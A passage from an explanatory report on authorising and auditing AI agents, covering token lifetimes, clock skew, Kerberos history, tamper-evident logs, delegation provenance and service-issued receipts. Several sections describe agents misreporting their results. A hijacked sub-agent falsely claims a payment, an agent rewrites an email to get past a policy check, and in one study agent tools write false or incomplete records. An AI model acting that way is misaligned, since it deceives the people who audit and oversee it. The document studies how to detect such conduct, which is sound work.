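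The three days are how long people took to send a notice, and Kolhe gives no figure for an automated signal. To limit a theft like the one at Cloudflare, where the export took just over three minutes, everything from detection to cancellation would have to happen within minutes, and sending the message is probably the fastest part of that process.

Attackers can also exploit automatic signals. If the booking firm cancels access whenever a partner such as Ana's company tells it to, someone who steals the partner's signing key can shut out legitimate users. The firm can limit the damage by accepting signals from each partner only about that partner's own users and agents.

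### Central issuers and decentralised identifiers

All the cross-company arrangements for Ana so far depend on an issuer or a domain name. A decentralised identifier (DID) is meant to avoid relying on a central authority. Its owner creates it and controls a document with its public keys, often through a blockchain, a shared record that no single organisation runs. According to Prakash, version 1.1 of the World Wide Web Consortium's DID standard became a Candidate Recommendation, a late draft stage, in March 2026.

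Supporters value this independence because no identity provider can take the identifier away, and an agent could keep it when its owner changes providers. Any verifier can also look up the key without a prior arrangement with the owner's issuer. Prakash rejects DIDs for agents, but he too criticises OAuth because each trust domain needs its own issuer and cannot check another's tokens until the two have agreed to trust each other. A central issuer is also an attractive target, since someone who steals its signing key can create grants in the name of every employee.

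Prakash first objects that DIDs require blockchain lookups, which add delay and may be unavailable when an agent needs them. This does not apply to DIDs that use a document on an ordinary website or consist of the public key itself, which are much like the two kinds of identifier in Prakash's own protocol. He also notes that the payments company Block dropped its DID project in late 2024 because people found the digital wallets awkward, but acknowledges that this is irrelevant to software agents.

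His stronger objection is that trust in a DID is circular. A signature proves that the caller controls the key behind the identifier, but not that Ana's company runs the agent or that Ana approved the trip. A party the booking firm already trusts has to confirm those facts in a signed statement, which is much the same job as an issuer's. That party also has to withdraw the statement if the agent is compromised, and a firm that checks the statement offline will learn of the withdrawal late.

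A central issuer suits companies that have a contract with each other, because it lets a company apply one policy to all its agents, see which services they connect to, and stop new grants in one place. A DID is more useful when the parties have no common identity provider, because it lets a firm recognise a returning agent and build up a record of its behaviour. But an attacker can create a new DID after each misuse, so a firm would have to give unfamiliar agents very little access. Booth and colleagues limited NIST's planned first project to agents that a company can see and control, excluding external agents from untrusted sources.

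## How long should authority last, and what if clocks disagree?

When servers check tokens offline, the expiry time is often the only firm limit on how long a hijacked agent keeps its access. A shorter lifetime protects better but creates more work for the issuer and can interrupt long tasks. The limit also depends on at least two machines' clocks, and those clocks never agree exactly.

### Authority as a lease

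A token with an expiry time stops working unless somebody renews it, which makes it a kind of lease. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as an agreement that gives its holder certain rights to something until a set time.

They designed leases for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server needs that computer's approval before accepting a change to the file. If the computer crashes or loses its connection, the server waits for the lease to expire and then accepts the change. Similarly, if Ana's company loses control of the travel agent, it can stop renewing the agent's tokens and wait for the last one to expire.

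Shorter leases reduce the wait but need more renewals. In Gray and Cheriton's model, a computer that reads a file R times a second and can rely on each lease for t seconds contacts the server once every 1 + Rt reads. At the rate they measured, 0.864 reads a second, a ten-second lease cut these contacts to about a tenth of the number needed without leases. Total traffic at the server was then 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired, so longer leases would have reduced traffic only slightly.

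The same arithmetic applies to tokens. An agent that makes a call every five seconds can use a five-minute token for about 60 calls, so it contacts the issuer 98% less often than if it needed a new token for each call. A 24-hour token saves most of the remaining 2% but can give a thief almost a day longer. For 10,000 agents that work continuously, and a thief who steals a token at a random moment, the trade-off looks like this:

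| Token lifetime | Average time left for the thief | Requests to the issuer per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 167 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 33 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 17 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2.8 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 0.1 |

Cutting a credential's lifetime from a day to an hour reduces the average time a thief can use it by 11.5 hours and adds fewer than three requests a second. Cutting it from five minutes to one reduces that time by only two minutes and adds about 133 requests a second.

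Very short lifetimes also make agents depend on the issuer being available. If the issuer fails for two minutes, every agent with a one-minute token has to stop. With one-hour tokens that expire at evenly spread times, only about 3% of the agents would need a new token during the failure.

A short token lifetime does not stop a thief who works quickly. The attacker who exported Cloudflare's support cases needed just over three minutes, less than the lifetime of a five-minute token. A short lifetime also gives little protection if the thief can renew the token, for example with a stolen refresh token that the issuer accepts without further proof.

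### Tasks that outlast their tokens

Some agents work for much longer than any sensible token lifetime. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of an agent that spends days or weeks preparing for a new employee's arrival by ordering equipment, creating an account in the personnel system and enrolling the person in benefit programmes. Tokens tied to a user's login session do not suit this work, because the session ends long before the task does. The paper proposes giving the agent a lasting identity of its own so it can keep authenticating without the user. It acknowledges that this identity would be a valuable target, since a thief could use it across several systems for a long time.

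Separating the long-term permission from the tokens used for the work can limit that risk. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls the long-term permission a standing delegation. The agent can use it only to obtain a short-lived grant for each round of work, not to act on another system. Suppose Ana wants the travel agent to check fares every morning for a month. The standing delegation would last 30 days, and each morning's grant might last ten minutes. Someone who stole one grant could use it for ten minutes at most, but an attacker who took over the program that creates the grants could keep creating them for the rest of the month, unless the company noticed and withdrew the standing delegation.

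*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also builds long authority out of repeated short grants, and requires a record of each renewal. It adds a rule for handovers:

τᵢ₊₁ ≤ τᵢ

Here τᵢ is the time limit on an agent's permission, and τᵢ₊₁ is the limit on the permission it passes to the next agent. A system must apply this rule to expiry times, not durations. Suppose the travel agent receives a ten-minute token at 09:00 and gives the payment sub-agent a new ten-minute token at 09:08. The durations are equal, but the sub-agent's token lasts until 09:18, eight minutes after the travel agent's authority has ended.

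A renewal is also a chance to check whether the task still needs the authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that was right when someone granted it but has since become outdated or excessive. Ana may have changed her mind, or the agent may have finished the booking at 09:02 and still hold a token until 09:10. A token can also expire in the middle of a task, and the system may issue another without checking what the first was for. The paper therefore recommends that the check consider the state of the task, the number of actions so far and the time of the last approval, as well as the token's age. If the task includes a payment, the renewed token must not restore a permission to pay that the agent has already used.

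Asking Ana at every renewal would be safer only if she read each request. Frequent prompts encourage people to choose "remember my approval", which brings back the long-lived permission that expiry was meant to avoid. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests reserving prompts for exceptional steps, such as a signing bonus above the usual limit. The agent can send such a request to the right person through a separate channel and continue other work while it waits.

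Expiry also does not stop work that another system has already accepted. Suppose the travel agent reserves a room at 09:09 and schedules the payment for noon. Its token expires at 09:10, but the booking firm may still take the payment at noon because it checked the token when it accepted the instruction. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe this problem for queued messages, reservations and scheduled jobs. They propose a "fence", which is a check at the system that finally carries out the action. The fence refuses anything that depends on the withdrawn authority.

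In Zhu and Wang's tests, a scheduled action still went through when the controller had only cancelled the task or only blocked new grants. With the fence in place, the receiving system refused the action, even after a restart. The tests used simulated services, so they show that the mechanism works as designed, but not that real providers would install it. If a provider offers neither a fence nor a way to look up unfinished work, Zhu and Wang require the result to be "indeterminate", so that nobody treats a timeout as proof that the agent's work has stopped.

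### How long a verifier really accepts a token

A five-minute token can work for longer than five minutes. The issuer calculates the expiry time from its own clock, and the verifier compares that time with a different clock. Many verifiers also allow some tolerance so that small clock errors do not cause refusals. The longest time from the token's creation to its last possible use is

W = L + f + g + s

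where L is the lifetime, f is how far the issuer's clock runs fast, g is the verifier's tolerance, and s is how far the verifier's clock runs slow. Suppose a token has a lifetime of 300 seconds, the issuer's clock is 20 seconds fast, the booking firm allows 60 seconds and its clock is 45 seconds slow:

W = 300 + 20 + 60 + 45 = 425 seconds

The token therefore works until just over seven minutes after its creation:

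| True time | Issuer's clock | Booking firm's clock | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | 09:00:20 | 08:59:15 | The issuer creates the token and writes 09:05:20 as its expiry time |
| 09:05:00 | 09:05:20 | 09:04:15 | The token has expired by the issuer's clock |
| 09:06:05 | 09:06:25 | 09:05:20 | The firm's clock reaches the expiry time |
| 09:07:05 | 09:07:25 | 09:06:20 | The firm's tolerance ends and it refuses the token |

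If the company stops renewing a hijacked agent's tokens at 09:00:00, it cannot rely on expiry until 09:07:05. It could not work this out from its own clock, by which the token had expired more than two minutes earlier.

Errors in the other direction shorten the window. If the issuer's clock were 20 seconds slow and the firm's 45 seconds fast, the token would work for 295 seconds with the tolerance and 235 without it. Gray and Cheriton found the same asymmetry in leases. A lease is unsafe if the party waiting for it to end has a fast clock, or if the party still using it has a slow one. The opposite errors only cause extra renewals.

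Clock errors matter most for the shortest-lived tokens. The same 125 extra seconds lengthen a 24-hour token's life by about 0.1% and a five-minute token's by 42%. A one-minute token would work for 185 seconds, more than three times its stated lifetime. An operator who wants one-minute tokens to expire after about a minute therefore also has to make the clocks more accurate and reduce the tolerance.

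To avoid having its requests refused, an agent must assume that its token will expire early. In Gray and Cheriton's lease scheme, the holder subtracts the delivery time and an allowance for clock error from the length of the lease. If a 300-second token takes two seconds to arrive and the clocks may differ by up to 60 seconds, the agent can rely on the token for 238 seconds and should renew it before then.

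The agent does not need an accurate clock to tell when its token expires. The issuer can send the lifetime as a number of seconds, and the agent can measure it with a timer. The booking firm cannot do this because it receives the token later and has only the written expiry time.

### How long to remember used identifiers

If the booking firm accepts each token only once, it must remember the token's identifier for as long as it would otherwise accept the token. Suppose the agent uses the five-minute token 30 seconds after it is created, and the firm keeps the identifier for five minutes from that first use. The firm deletes the identifier at 09:05:30 but would accept the token until 09:07:05. During those 95 seconds, it would accept a thief's copy as a new token.

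The verifier can safely delete a token's identifier only after its own clock has passed the expiry time plus the tolerance. Because the verifier uses the same clock to reject the token and to delete the identifier, a steady error in that clock doesn't create a period when the identifier is gone but the token is still accepted.

Correcting the clock can still allow a used token to be accepted again. If the firm's clock is ten minutes fast, the firm deletes some identifiers of used tokens early. When an administrator sets the clock right, tokens that the firm had just treated as expired become valid again, but the firm no longer has a record of which ones were used. The firm could keep identifiers for longer than the largest correction it expects, or refuse all tokens created before the correction.

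DPoP proofs need similar care because they have a creation time but no expiry time. Fett and colleagues let servers accept creation times seconds or minutes in the future, so a server must remember identifiers for longer. If a server accepts proofs up to 60 seconds ahead of its clock and up to 180 seconds old, a proof could remain acceptable for 240 seconds after it first arrives. At 1,000 requests a second, the server must remember 240,000 identifiers, compared with 180,000 without the 60-second allowance.

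### Kerberos and synchronised clocks

These problems are much older than AI agents. Kerberos, a login system MIT developed in the 1980s, uses encrypted tickets to let a person reach many services after entering a password once. The user's computer sends an encrypted timestamp with each ticket. The service rejects timestamps that are too old, so the computers' clocks have to agree.

Kerberos descends from a protocol that Needham and Schroeder published in 1978. That protocol used challenge and response rather than clocks. The receiver sent a fresh random number, and the sender returned it encrypted. In 1981, Denning and Sacco pointed out that old session keys in the protocol never expired, so a thief could keep using a stolen one. They recommended timestamps, which also saved at least one message.

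Kerberos allowed clocks to differ by up to five minutes. Davis, Geer and Ts'o (1996), in *Kerberos With Clocks Adrift*, recall that the developers chose this figure somewhat arbitrarily, when many administrators still set clocks by hand. This gave an attacker five minutes to replay a captured message. Kerberos blocked such replays with a replay cache, in which each service keeps every timestamp it receives for five minutes. A service that restarts may lose its cache, so Davis and colleagues suggest that it reject all timestamps from before the restart. This doesn't suit services that start afresh for every request, because they cannot determine when the interruption occurred.

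Bellovin and Merritt pointed out in 1990 that Kerberos needs correct clocks to authenticate messages, but a computer needs authenticated messages to set its clock safely. A computer that restarts after a power failure may have the wrong time, and an attacker who replays the previous day's network traffic could make it accept an old, stolen key as new.

*A Security Risk of Depending on Synchronized Clocks* (Gong, 1992) shows that a clock failure can create a risk that continues after the clock is corrected. Messages sent while the clock was fast have timestamps in the future, and correcting the clock does not change them. If the travel agent's operator finds a fast clock, they should also consider replacing the keys or tokens the agent used while the clock was wrong.

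Davis and colleagues showed that users' computers do not need synchronised clocks at all. If the travel agent used their method, it would work like this:

1. The agent sends the login server a value that it has never used before.
2. The server returns that value in encrypted form, together with a ticket and the ticket's creation time. The returned value proves that the reply is new.
3. The agent compares the creation time with its own clock. If the ticket shows 09:00 and the agent's clock shows 08:47, the agent records a difference of 13 minutes.
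4. The agent adds 13 minutes whenever it writes a timestamp. When its clock shows 08:50, it writes 09:03.

The agent never changes its own clock. It has to repeat the exchange from time to time because clocks drift, but users already renewed their tickets daily. *Kerberos Security With Clocks Adrift* (Davis and Geer, 1995) described an earlier version, which added an optional exchange that servers would have had to support. The 1996 version used a field that servers already returned, so only the software on users' computers had to change.

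This method also avoids the future timestamps behind Gong's finding, because the reply takes time to arrive and the agent's adjusted clock therefore runs slightly behind the server's. Davis and colleagues thought clocks this close would let Kerberos shorten its five-minute window to between 5 and 15 seconds. Their design still requires the login servers to have the correct time and the agent never to repeat a challenge value. If a value repeats, an attacker who has stolen the old session key can replay the old reply.

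### Current rules for wrong clocks

FAPI 2.0, the strict version of OAuth first developed for finance, limits how far in the future a timestamp can be. Under Fett, Tonge and Heenan's rules, an issuer must accept a JWT's creation or start time if it is up to 10 seconds ahead of the issuer's own clock, and reject it if it is more than 60 seconds ahead. Between 10 and 60 seconds, each issuer can decide. If the travel agent signs a statement to prove its identity and its clock is 8 seconds fast, the issuer must accept the timestamp. If the clock is 40 seconds fast, the issuer may accept the timestamp, but at 90 seconds it must reject it.

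FAPI 2.0 sets the lower limit because a clock difference of a few hundred milliseconds can make a server reject a new JWT as "issued in the future". According to the specification, accepting timestamps up to 10 seconds ahead does not affect security and prevents many of these failures. Some groups of companies needed 30 seconds to eliminate them. The upper limit is meant to stop developers from switching off the time check in response to such errors. According to Postnikov (2025), in *Implementer's Guide*, the rule was new in the final version of FAPI 2.0, and the OpenID Foundation's conformance tests cover it.

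The rule does not limit how long a server may keep accepting a token after it expires. A company can therefore comply and still have a long acceptance window if its servers accept tokens for several minutes after expiry.

Some clocks are wrong by hours or days. Jacob Ideskog, chief technology officer of the identity software company Curity, described one cause on the OAuth mailing list. When his company strictly checked the creation times of DPoP proofs, it found that "more than a few" users had changed their phone clocks by that much, often to gain credit in games. He gave no counts, so it is unclear how common the problem is. An agent running on one of these phones would have the same wrong clock.

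Accepting proofs that are days old would solve this but would also give thieves days to replay them. Ideskog proposed relying on the server's nonce instead, and the final DPoP standard allows this. The booking firm puts its own time into the nonce, in a form that only the firm can create. The agent copies the nonce into its next proof and doesn't need to understand it. When the proof arrives, the firm reads the earlier time from the nonce and calculates how long ago that was.

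Suppose the agent's phone is three days fast and signs a proof dated 4 December. The proof contains a nonce that the firm sent at 09:02:50 on 1 December, ten seconds before the proof arrived. The firm ignores the phone's date and treats the nonce as ten seconds old. Fett and colleagues note that the result is the same however wrong the client's clock is. If several servers answer for the firm, they must be able to read one another's nonces and have similar clocks. The access token still has an expiry time set by the issuer, so a difference between the issuer's clock and the firm's can still cause errors.

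FAPI offers a simpler remedy for clients that prove their identity with signed JWTs. The agent can read the date that web servers normally include in their replies and use it to correct the timestamps in its JWTs, much as in the 1996 Kerberos design.

### Secure sources of time

Most computers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). Basic NTP does not authenticate replies, so an attacker on the network can supply a false time. If the attacker set the booking firm's clock back by an hour, the firm would accept tokens that had expired during the past hour. Setting the clock forward by an hour would make the firm reject Ana's genuine ten-minute token.

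NTP has long been able to authenticate replies with shared keys, but in 1996 Davis and colleagues noted that it had no way to distribute or replace those keys. Network Time Security, which the IETF standardised in 2020, provides one. A computer makes an encrypted connection to a key server, which proves its identity with a certificate and supplies fresh keys. The computer then uses these keys to check that each time message is genuine, unaltered and a reply to its latest request.

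An attacker can still delay a genuine message. NTP assumes that messages take equally long in both directions, so if the attacker holds back only the reply by d seconds, the computer's estimate of the time is wrong by d/2. The computer can limit this error by measuring the full round trip and ignoring exchanges that take too long. If it ignores those longer than one second, such delays can shift its estimate by at most about half a second, which is small compared with FAPI's 10 seconds.

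Network Time Security also has a version of the Kerberos start-up problem. Certificates have start and end dates, and a computer whose clock isn't set cannot check whether the key server's certificate is current. Roughtime, a protocol Google engineers introduced in 2016, can help. It is designed to be accurate to within about ten seconds, and the time servers' public keys can be built into the client, so the client doesn't need to check a certificate's dates.

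In Roughtime, the client sends a random value, and the server signs that value together with the current time. The client then queries a second server with a value derived from the first server's reply, which proves that the second reply came after the first. If the second server's time is clearly earlier than the first's, at least one of them is wrong, and the client has signed evidence that it can show to others. With more servers, the client can usually tell which one to distrust. A machine can set its clock approximately with Roughtime and then more precisely with Network Time Security.

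Both protocols protect time messages on the network. They do not help if an intruder with administrator rights on the verifier's machine changes the clock directly, or if a trusted time server sends false times and the client checks no other server.

No published study appears to have tested clock attacks on AI agents. A threat model in which the issuer and verifier are trusted also relies, at least implicitly, on their clocks. The acceptance-window formula can be used to predict how moving either clock would affect an agent's tokens, because the calculation is the same whatever program holds the token. It cannot be used to predict how often attackers could move a clock in practice, or what an AI model would do after a series of unexplained refusals.

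### Clock skew and the order of events

Tokens can tolerate clock errors of several seconds, but errors of a few milliseconds can make timestamps from different machines show events in the wrong order. Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems*, using a series of programs that passed requests to a language model and processed its output. Each stage ran on a separate machine in the same rack. They synchronised the clocks, then added a fixed error of 0 to 50 milliseconds to the timestamps from the machine that ran the model.

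The recorded order of messages was always possible with clock errors of up to 3 milliseconds. At 5 milliseconds, the records began to show messages arriving before they were sent. The system still produced correct output at the same speed, so an operator watching only for failures or delays would have noticed nothing. The result was the same with two messaging systems.

The threshold depends on how quickly messages travel. If a message takes 4 milliseconds and the sender's clock is 5 milliseconds ahead of the receiver's, the message appears to arrive 1 millisecond before it left. Sharma and colleagues express the general condition as

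ε < Δt_min

where ε is the largest clock error between two stages and Δt_min is the shortest real time between the events to be ordered. A message between distant companies takes longer than one within a rack, so their records could tolerate a larger error. But FAPI's 10-second allowance is 2,000 times the error that caused trouble in this experiment.

For example, the travel agent might receive Ana's approval at 09:03:00.000 and send the payment 200 milliseconds later. If the booking firm's clock is one second slow, the payment's timestamp in its log will be about 0.8 seconds earlier than the approval. Someone comparing the two logs could conclude that the agent paid without permission.

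Errors of this size are realistic. In early runs, automatic time services sometimes left the clocks on the researchers' machines more than 600 milliseconds apart, so the researchers switched those services off and set the clocks by hand. The number of impossible sequences also changed during longer runs and sometimes fell, which they attribute to the clocks drifting relative to each other. So even if a check finds no impossible sequences now, earlier records may still be in the wrong order.

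The experiment used one small system and excluded deliberate changes to clocks. It measured timestamps in a fixed series of programs, not in agents that choose their own actions. An attacker who controlled a clock could presumably set it so that events appeared in a false but possible order, which a search for impossible sequences would not detect.

Sharma and colleagues suggest a warning signal that switches on whenever the last 30 seconds of records contain an impossible sequence, so that automated systems stop relying on the timestamps. Machines can also record the order of events without using the time. In Lamport's 1978 scheme, each machine keeps a counter, increases it at every event and includes it in every message. A machine that receives a message moves its own counter past the number in that message. If Ana's approval has number 41, the payment that follows from it must have a higher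 number, even if the booking firm's clock is an hour slow. The counters cannot show how much time passed between the two events, so the firm still needs a clock to decide whether the approval had expired.

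## Can the record show who authorised an action?

If the travel agent logs in to the booking firm with Ana's password, the firm's log looks the same as if she had paid for the trip herself. If she later disputes the charge, nobody can tell from the log whether she changed her mind, the model made a mistake or a hotel's page hijacked the agent. The OpenID Foundation group says that sharing a login this way also weakens rate limits and software that looks for unusual behaviour, because both assume that each login belongs to one actor with fairly steady habits.

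Giving the agent its own identity solves only part of the problem. The group warns that in a chain of several agents, the last service may receive only the name of the agent that called it, without the names of the person or the agents in between.

### What an entry should contain

The group wants systems to log every step in the life of a token: who issued it, which agent received it, the person behind the request, its scope and audience, how long it is valid, any narrowing along the way, and the final decision. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an IETF draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), has a similar minimum list. According to a summary in a related IETF draft, that list also includes the tool, an identifier for matching entries in different logs, and any revocation.

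Neither list requires the exact values in a call, such as who receives a payment. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out this gap in the IETF minimum. An entry for Ana's payment that includes those values might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | ana, logged in at ana-company-issuer |
| Agents in the chain | travel agent, then payment sub-agent |
| Action | pay 460 dollars to booking-firm for booking 812 |
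| Grant | pay-booking-812, derived from token 7f3a91c2 |
| Approval | payee, booking and amount, approved at 09:02:40 |
| Decision | allowed by the booking firm's server under payment policy 3 |
| Time | 09:03:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, by the firm's clock |
| Result | paid, receipt 5520 |
| Matching identifier | trip-812-a |
| Written by | the booking firm's payment server |

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If no log entry names the payee, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether the money went to approved payees, however many payments it lists. The correct verdict is then "undecidable" rather than a violation.

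The log should also include refusals and repeated attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and then gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the last email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent tried to get around the policy.

### Detecting changes with a hash chain

In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof way. The usual technique, a hash chain, makes changes detectable but does not prevent them. The hash stored with each entry covers that entry and the hash before it:

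h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ record(i))

H is again a hash function, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Suppose that someone changes the amount in the second of three entries. With shortened, invented hashes, the result is:

| i | Record | Stored hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana approves 460 dollars for booking 812 | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | The sub-agent pays 460 dollars (changed to 360) | 7be2 | c90f |
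| 3 | The firm confirms the payment | 15d8 | e367 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets c90f for entry 2, but the log has 7be2. If the culprit also replaced that stored hash with c90f, the mismatch appears at entry 3 instead, because the hash stored there, 15d8, was calculated from 7be2.

But anyone can compute a hash, so the log's owner can replace every hash from entry 2 onward and produce a consistent chain. Signatures on the entries stop outsiders from doing this, but not an owner who holds the signing key. The owner can also delete entry 3, since the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves.

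An outside checkpoint limits both kinds of fraud. Suppose Ana's company sends an auditor the number of entries (3) and the latest hash (15d8) at 09:05. The auditor learns almost nothing about the contents, but can later reject a chain that ends in e367 or has only two entries. Entries written after the latest checkpoint are unprotected, so a company that sends a checkpoint every hour could still rewrite up to an hour of its log.

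A dishonest owner might also keep two versions of the log and show each to different people. If several independent witnesses must sign each checkpoint and refuse any that conflicts with an earlier one, the owner would have to deceive or recruit enough of them to get both versions signed.

These protections add little delay. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that checks each tool call and writes a signed, hash-chained record of it. Checking and recording a call took a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis recorded the agent that made each call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

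### Human Delegation Provenance

The company's log stays with the company, but the booking firm may want evidence of Ana's approval with the request itself. The Human Delegation Provenance protocol, by Dalugoda, puts that evidence in a token that grows at each handover. Each handover is called a hop. For Ana's trip, it would work like this:

1. The issuer writes a header with the session and expiry time, Ana's identifier, and the scope she approved. The scope includes her purpose in ordinary language and may include a list of tools and a maximum number of hops. The issuer signs all of this with its private key K, giving s₀ = Sign(K, header, person, scope).
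2. The travel agent's entry, hop₁, contains its identifier, the time and a summary of its action. Its signature is s₁ = Sign(K, s₀, hop₁).
3. The payment sub-agent's entry follows in the same way, with s₂ = Sign(K, s₀, hop₁, s₁, hop₂).
4. The booking firm checks the version, the expiry time, the first signature, the numbering of the hops, each hop's signature, the maximum number of hops and the session.

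The firm can do all this offline because it needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and a clock. Changing hop₁ invalidates both s₁ and s₂.

The end of the chain is less protected. The token was already valid when it contained only hop₁, so someone who deletes hop₂ and s₂ is left with a valid token. The firm could notice the deletion only if it knew from another source that the sub-agent had taken part. Biscuit tokens do not have this weakness.

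In the first version, the issuer's key signs every hop, so a valid signature does not show that the sub-agent itself produced its entry. Dalugoda planned to give agents their own keys in a later version.

Dalugoda evaluates the protocol with a security argument and performance estimates, but no experiment. Dalugoda estimates that a ten-hop token would take under 2 milliseconds to verify and occupy about 4 to 8 kilobytes. Encoding the token for a web header adds a third to its size, so the largest tokens would exceed the 8-kilobyte header limit that Prakash cites. The protocol lets an agent send a reference to a stored token instead.

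### When agents report their own results

A hijacked sub-agent could record a genuine hop with a false summary, and Dalugoda acknowledges that the protocol cannot detect this. A later revision, published as an IETF draft, describes each entry as a record of the agent's "declared action".

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol has the same difficulty with results. When an agent finishes, it can add a signed completion block to its token, giving the status, the cost and a hash of the result. Suppose the payment sub-agent sends 460 dollars to the wrong account and reports that it paid the booking firm. The signature proves which agent made the false report, and the hash stops the agent from substituting a different result later, but neither shows where the money went.

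The protocol offers two stronger levels of evidence, both optional. The agent that delegated the task can check the result and add its own signature, or an outside party such as a human reviewer can do so. A second signature helps only if the signer checks something other than the sub-agent's report. For example, the travel agent would have to ask the booking firm whether the money arrived.

The program around the model can also create a signed receipt for each tool call, as in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026). If the model claims that a search returned five results but the receipt shows three, the program detects the difference. It also detects calls that the model invented or did not report.

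These receipts are only as reliable as the program that writes them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the coding tool Aider write false records protected by a hash chain. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after Aider wrote them.

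### Receipts from the receiving system

The booking firm is in a better position to report a payment, since its server receives the request and the agent does not control that server. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the receiving service writes the receipt:

1. The issuer includes the company's public encryption key in Ana's token. The issuer's signature prevents the agent from substituting another key.
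2. After handling the payment request, the firm's server writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and the reply, the outcome and the time.
3. The server encrypts the receipt for the company, signs it with the firm's own key and publishes it in a public log whose checkpoints outside witnesses sign.
4. The company finds the receipt by the hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts it.

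Someone who stole the firm's signing key could backdate receipts to before the theft. Sello therefore checks whether the key was still valid when the public log accepted the receipt, not at the time written in it.

On a laptop with a simulated log, the service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and the owner took about 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Each receipt is 467 bytes. These times exclude the network delay of publishing to a real log.

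The receipt shows which token the firm received but not who sent it, so a thief using a stolen bearer token would also leave genuine receipts. It contains only hashes of the request and reply, so the company needs its own copy of the request to confirm the amount. If Ana complains that the firm overcharged her, the receipt is not independent evidence, because the firm issued it.

A missing receipt proves little, because the agent may have done nothing or may have used a service that does not issue receipts. The log's operator could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass verification. Figuera suggests publishing each receipt in several logs, or downloading the whole log and searching it locally. The larger obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera reported that none had adopted the protocol.

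### How well people and tools check records

Dai and colleagues tested whether a reader can work out what an agent did from its record. They ran five coding agents on 14 software tasks and gave the records to three language models to investigate. The models correctly named the software fault the agent had addressed in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs. When given only the final code, they did so in 17% of runs or fewer.

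They did much worse at noticing changes to a record. The researchers altered 115 records in one place each, by removing, adding or rewriting an item, and also showed the readers the originals:

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Original records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

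The models also overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of passages supported by something other than the agent's own words.

Keeping a second record exposed alterations much better than reading the agent's own record more carefully. The researchers logged the messages between each agent program and its model, the processes the program started and the files it changed, and kept this log where the program could not reach it. In a new set of runs, a simple comparison of the two records found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, even though nobody had tampered with it.

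A model that knew all the comparison's rules could exploit one weakness in it. All 35 false entries that repeated a genuine sentence from the record got through. After the researchers changed one line of the rules, the comparison caught all 50 false entries in the next round.

The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and the investigators had to explain what happened, not who had authorised it. The results are therefore better evidence about detecting false records than about tracing a payment back to Ana.

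Investigators may have no usable log. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so someone with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When all agent identifiers were removed, the figure was only 21.5% to 24.5%. If that is ordinary accuracy, it is about what random guessing would achieve with four or five agents. The method also identifies only which agent wrote the text, so it could not show who approved a payment.

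### Joining logs from different organisations

To trace Ana's payment, an investigator would compare three logs: the issuer's record of the grant, the agents' record of their calls, and the booking firm's record of the payment. Zhao works through a similar, invented case in which a company claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside:

| What the logs contain | Finding |
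|---|---|
| The issuer recorded a grant, and the mail server delivered the same file to the same recipient four seconds later | This email followed the policy |
| The agent recorded a confirmation in its chat window, but the issuer's complete log has no grant | This email broke the policy |
| The agent's entry names no grant, and the issuer's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| The agent's signed log has three emails, but the mail server has four from the same account | Undecidable for the fourth, because a person may have sent it |

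The second email is enough to disprove the company's claim, but such a claim is harder to prove. Suppose the payment sub-agent makes a second, unapproved payment and leaves it out of its log. Its log is then identical to that of an agent that paid only once, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. Zhao uses this argument to prove that no sound method can confirm such a claim unless independent records would reveal every violation.

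Matching logs from different organisations requires a shared identifier. Timestamps are a poor substitute because clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft published through the IETF, would send audit information with each request so that every organisation could record the same context. The identifier must also be preserved each time tokens are exchanged between issuers, or later log entries can't be matched to earlier ones.

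### Keeping secrets and personal data out of the log

A detailed log is useful to a thief, as the leak of Claude Code's saved approvals showed. A log can record a token's hash instead of the token itself, as Sello does, so that readers of the log cannot use the token. Figuera requires the token to have at least 128 bits of randomness, since otherwise somebody might guess it and look up its receipts.

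Hashing alone doesn't protect Ana's passport number, because there are few enough possible numbers for an attacker to hash them all and look for a match. The company could hash the number together with a long random value, and store the number and the random value outside the log. An auditor with access to both could still verify the entry.

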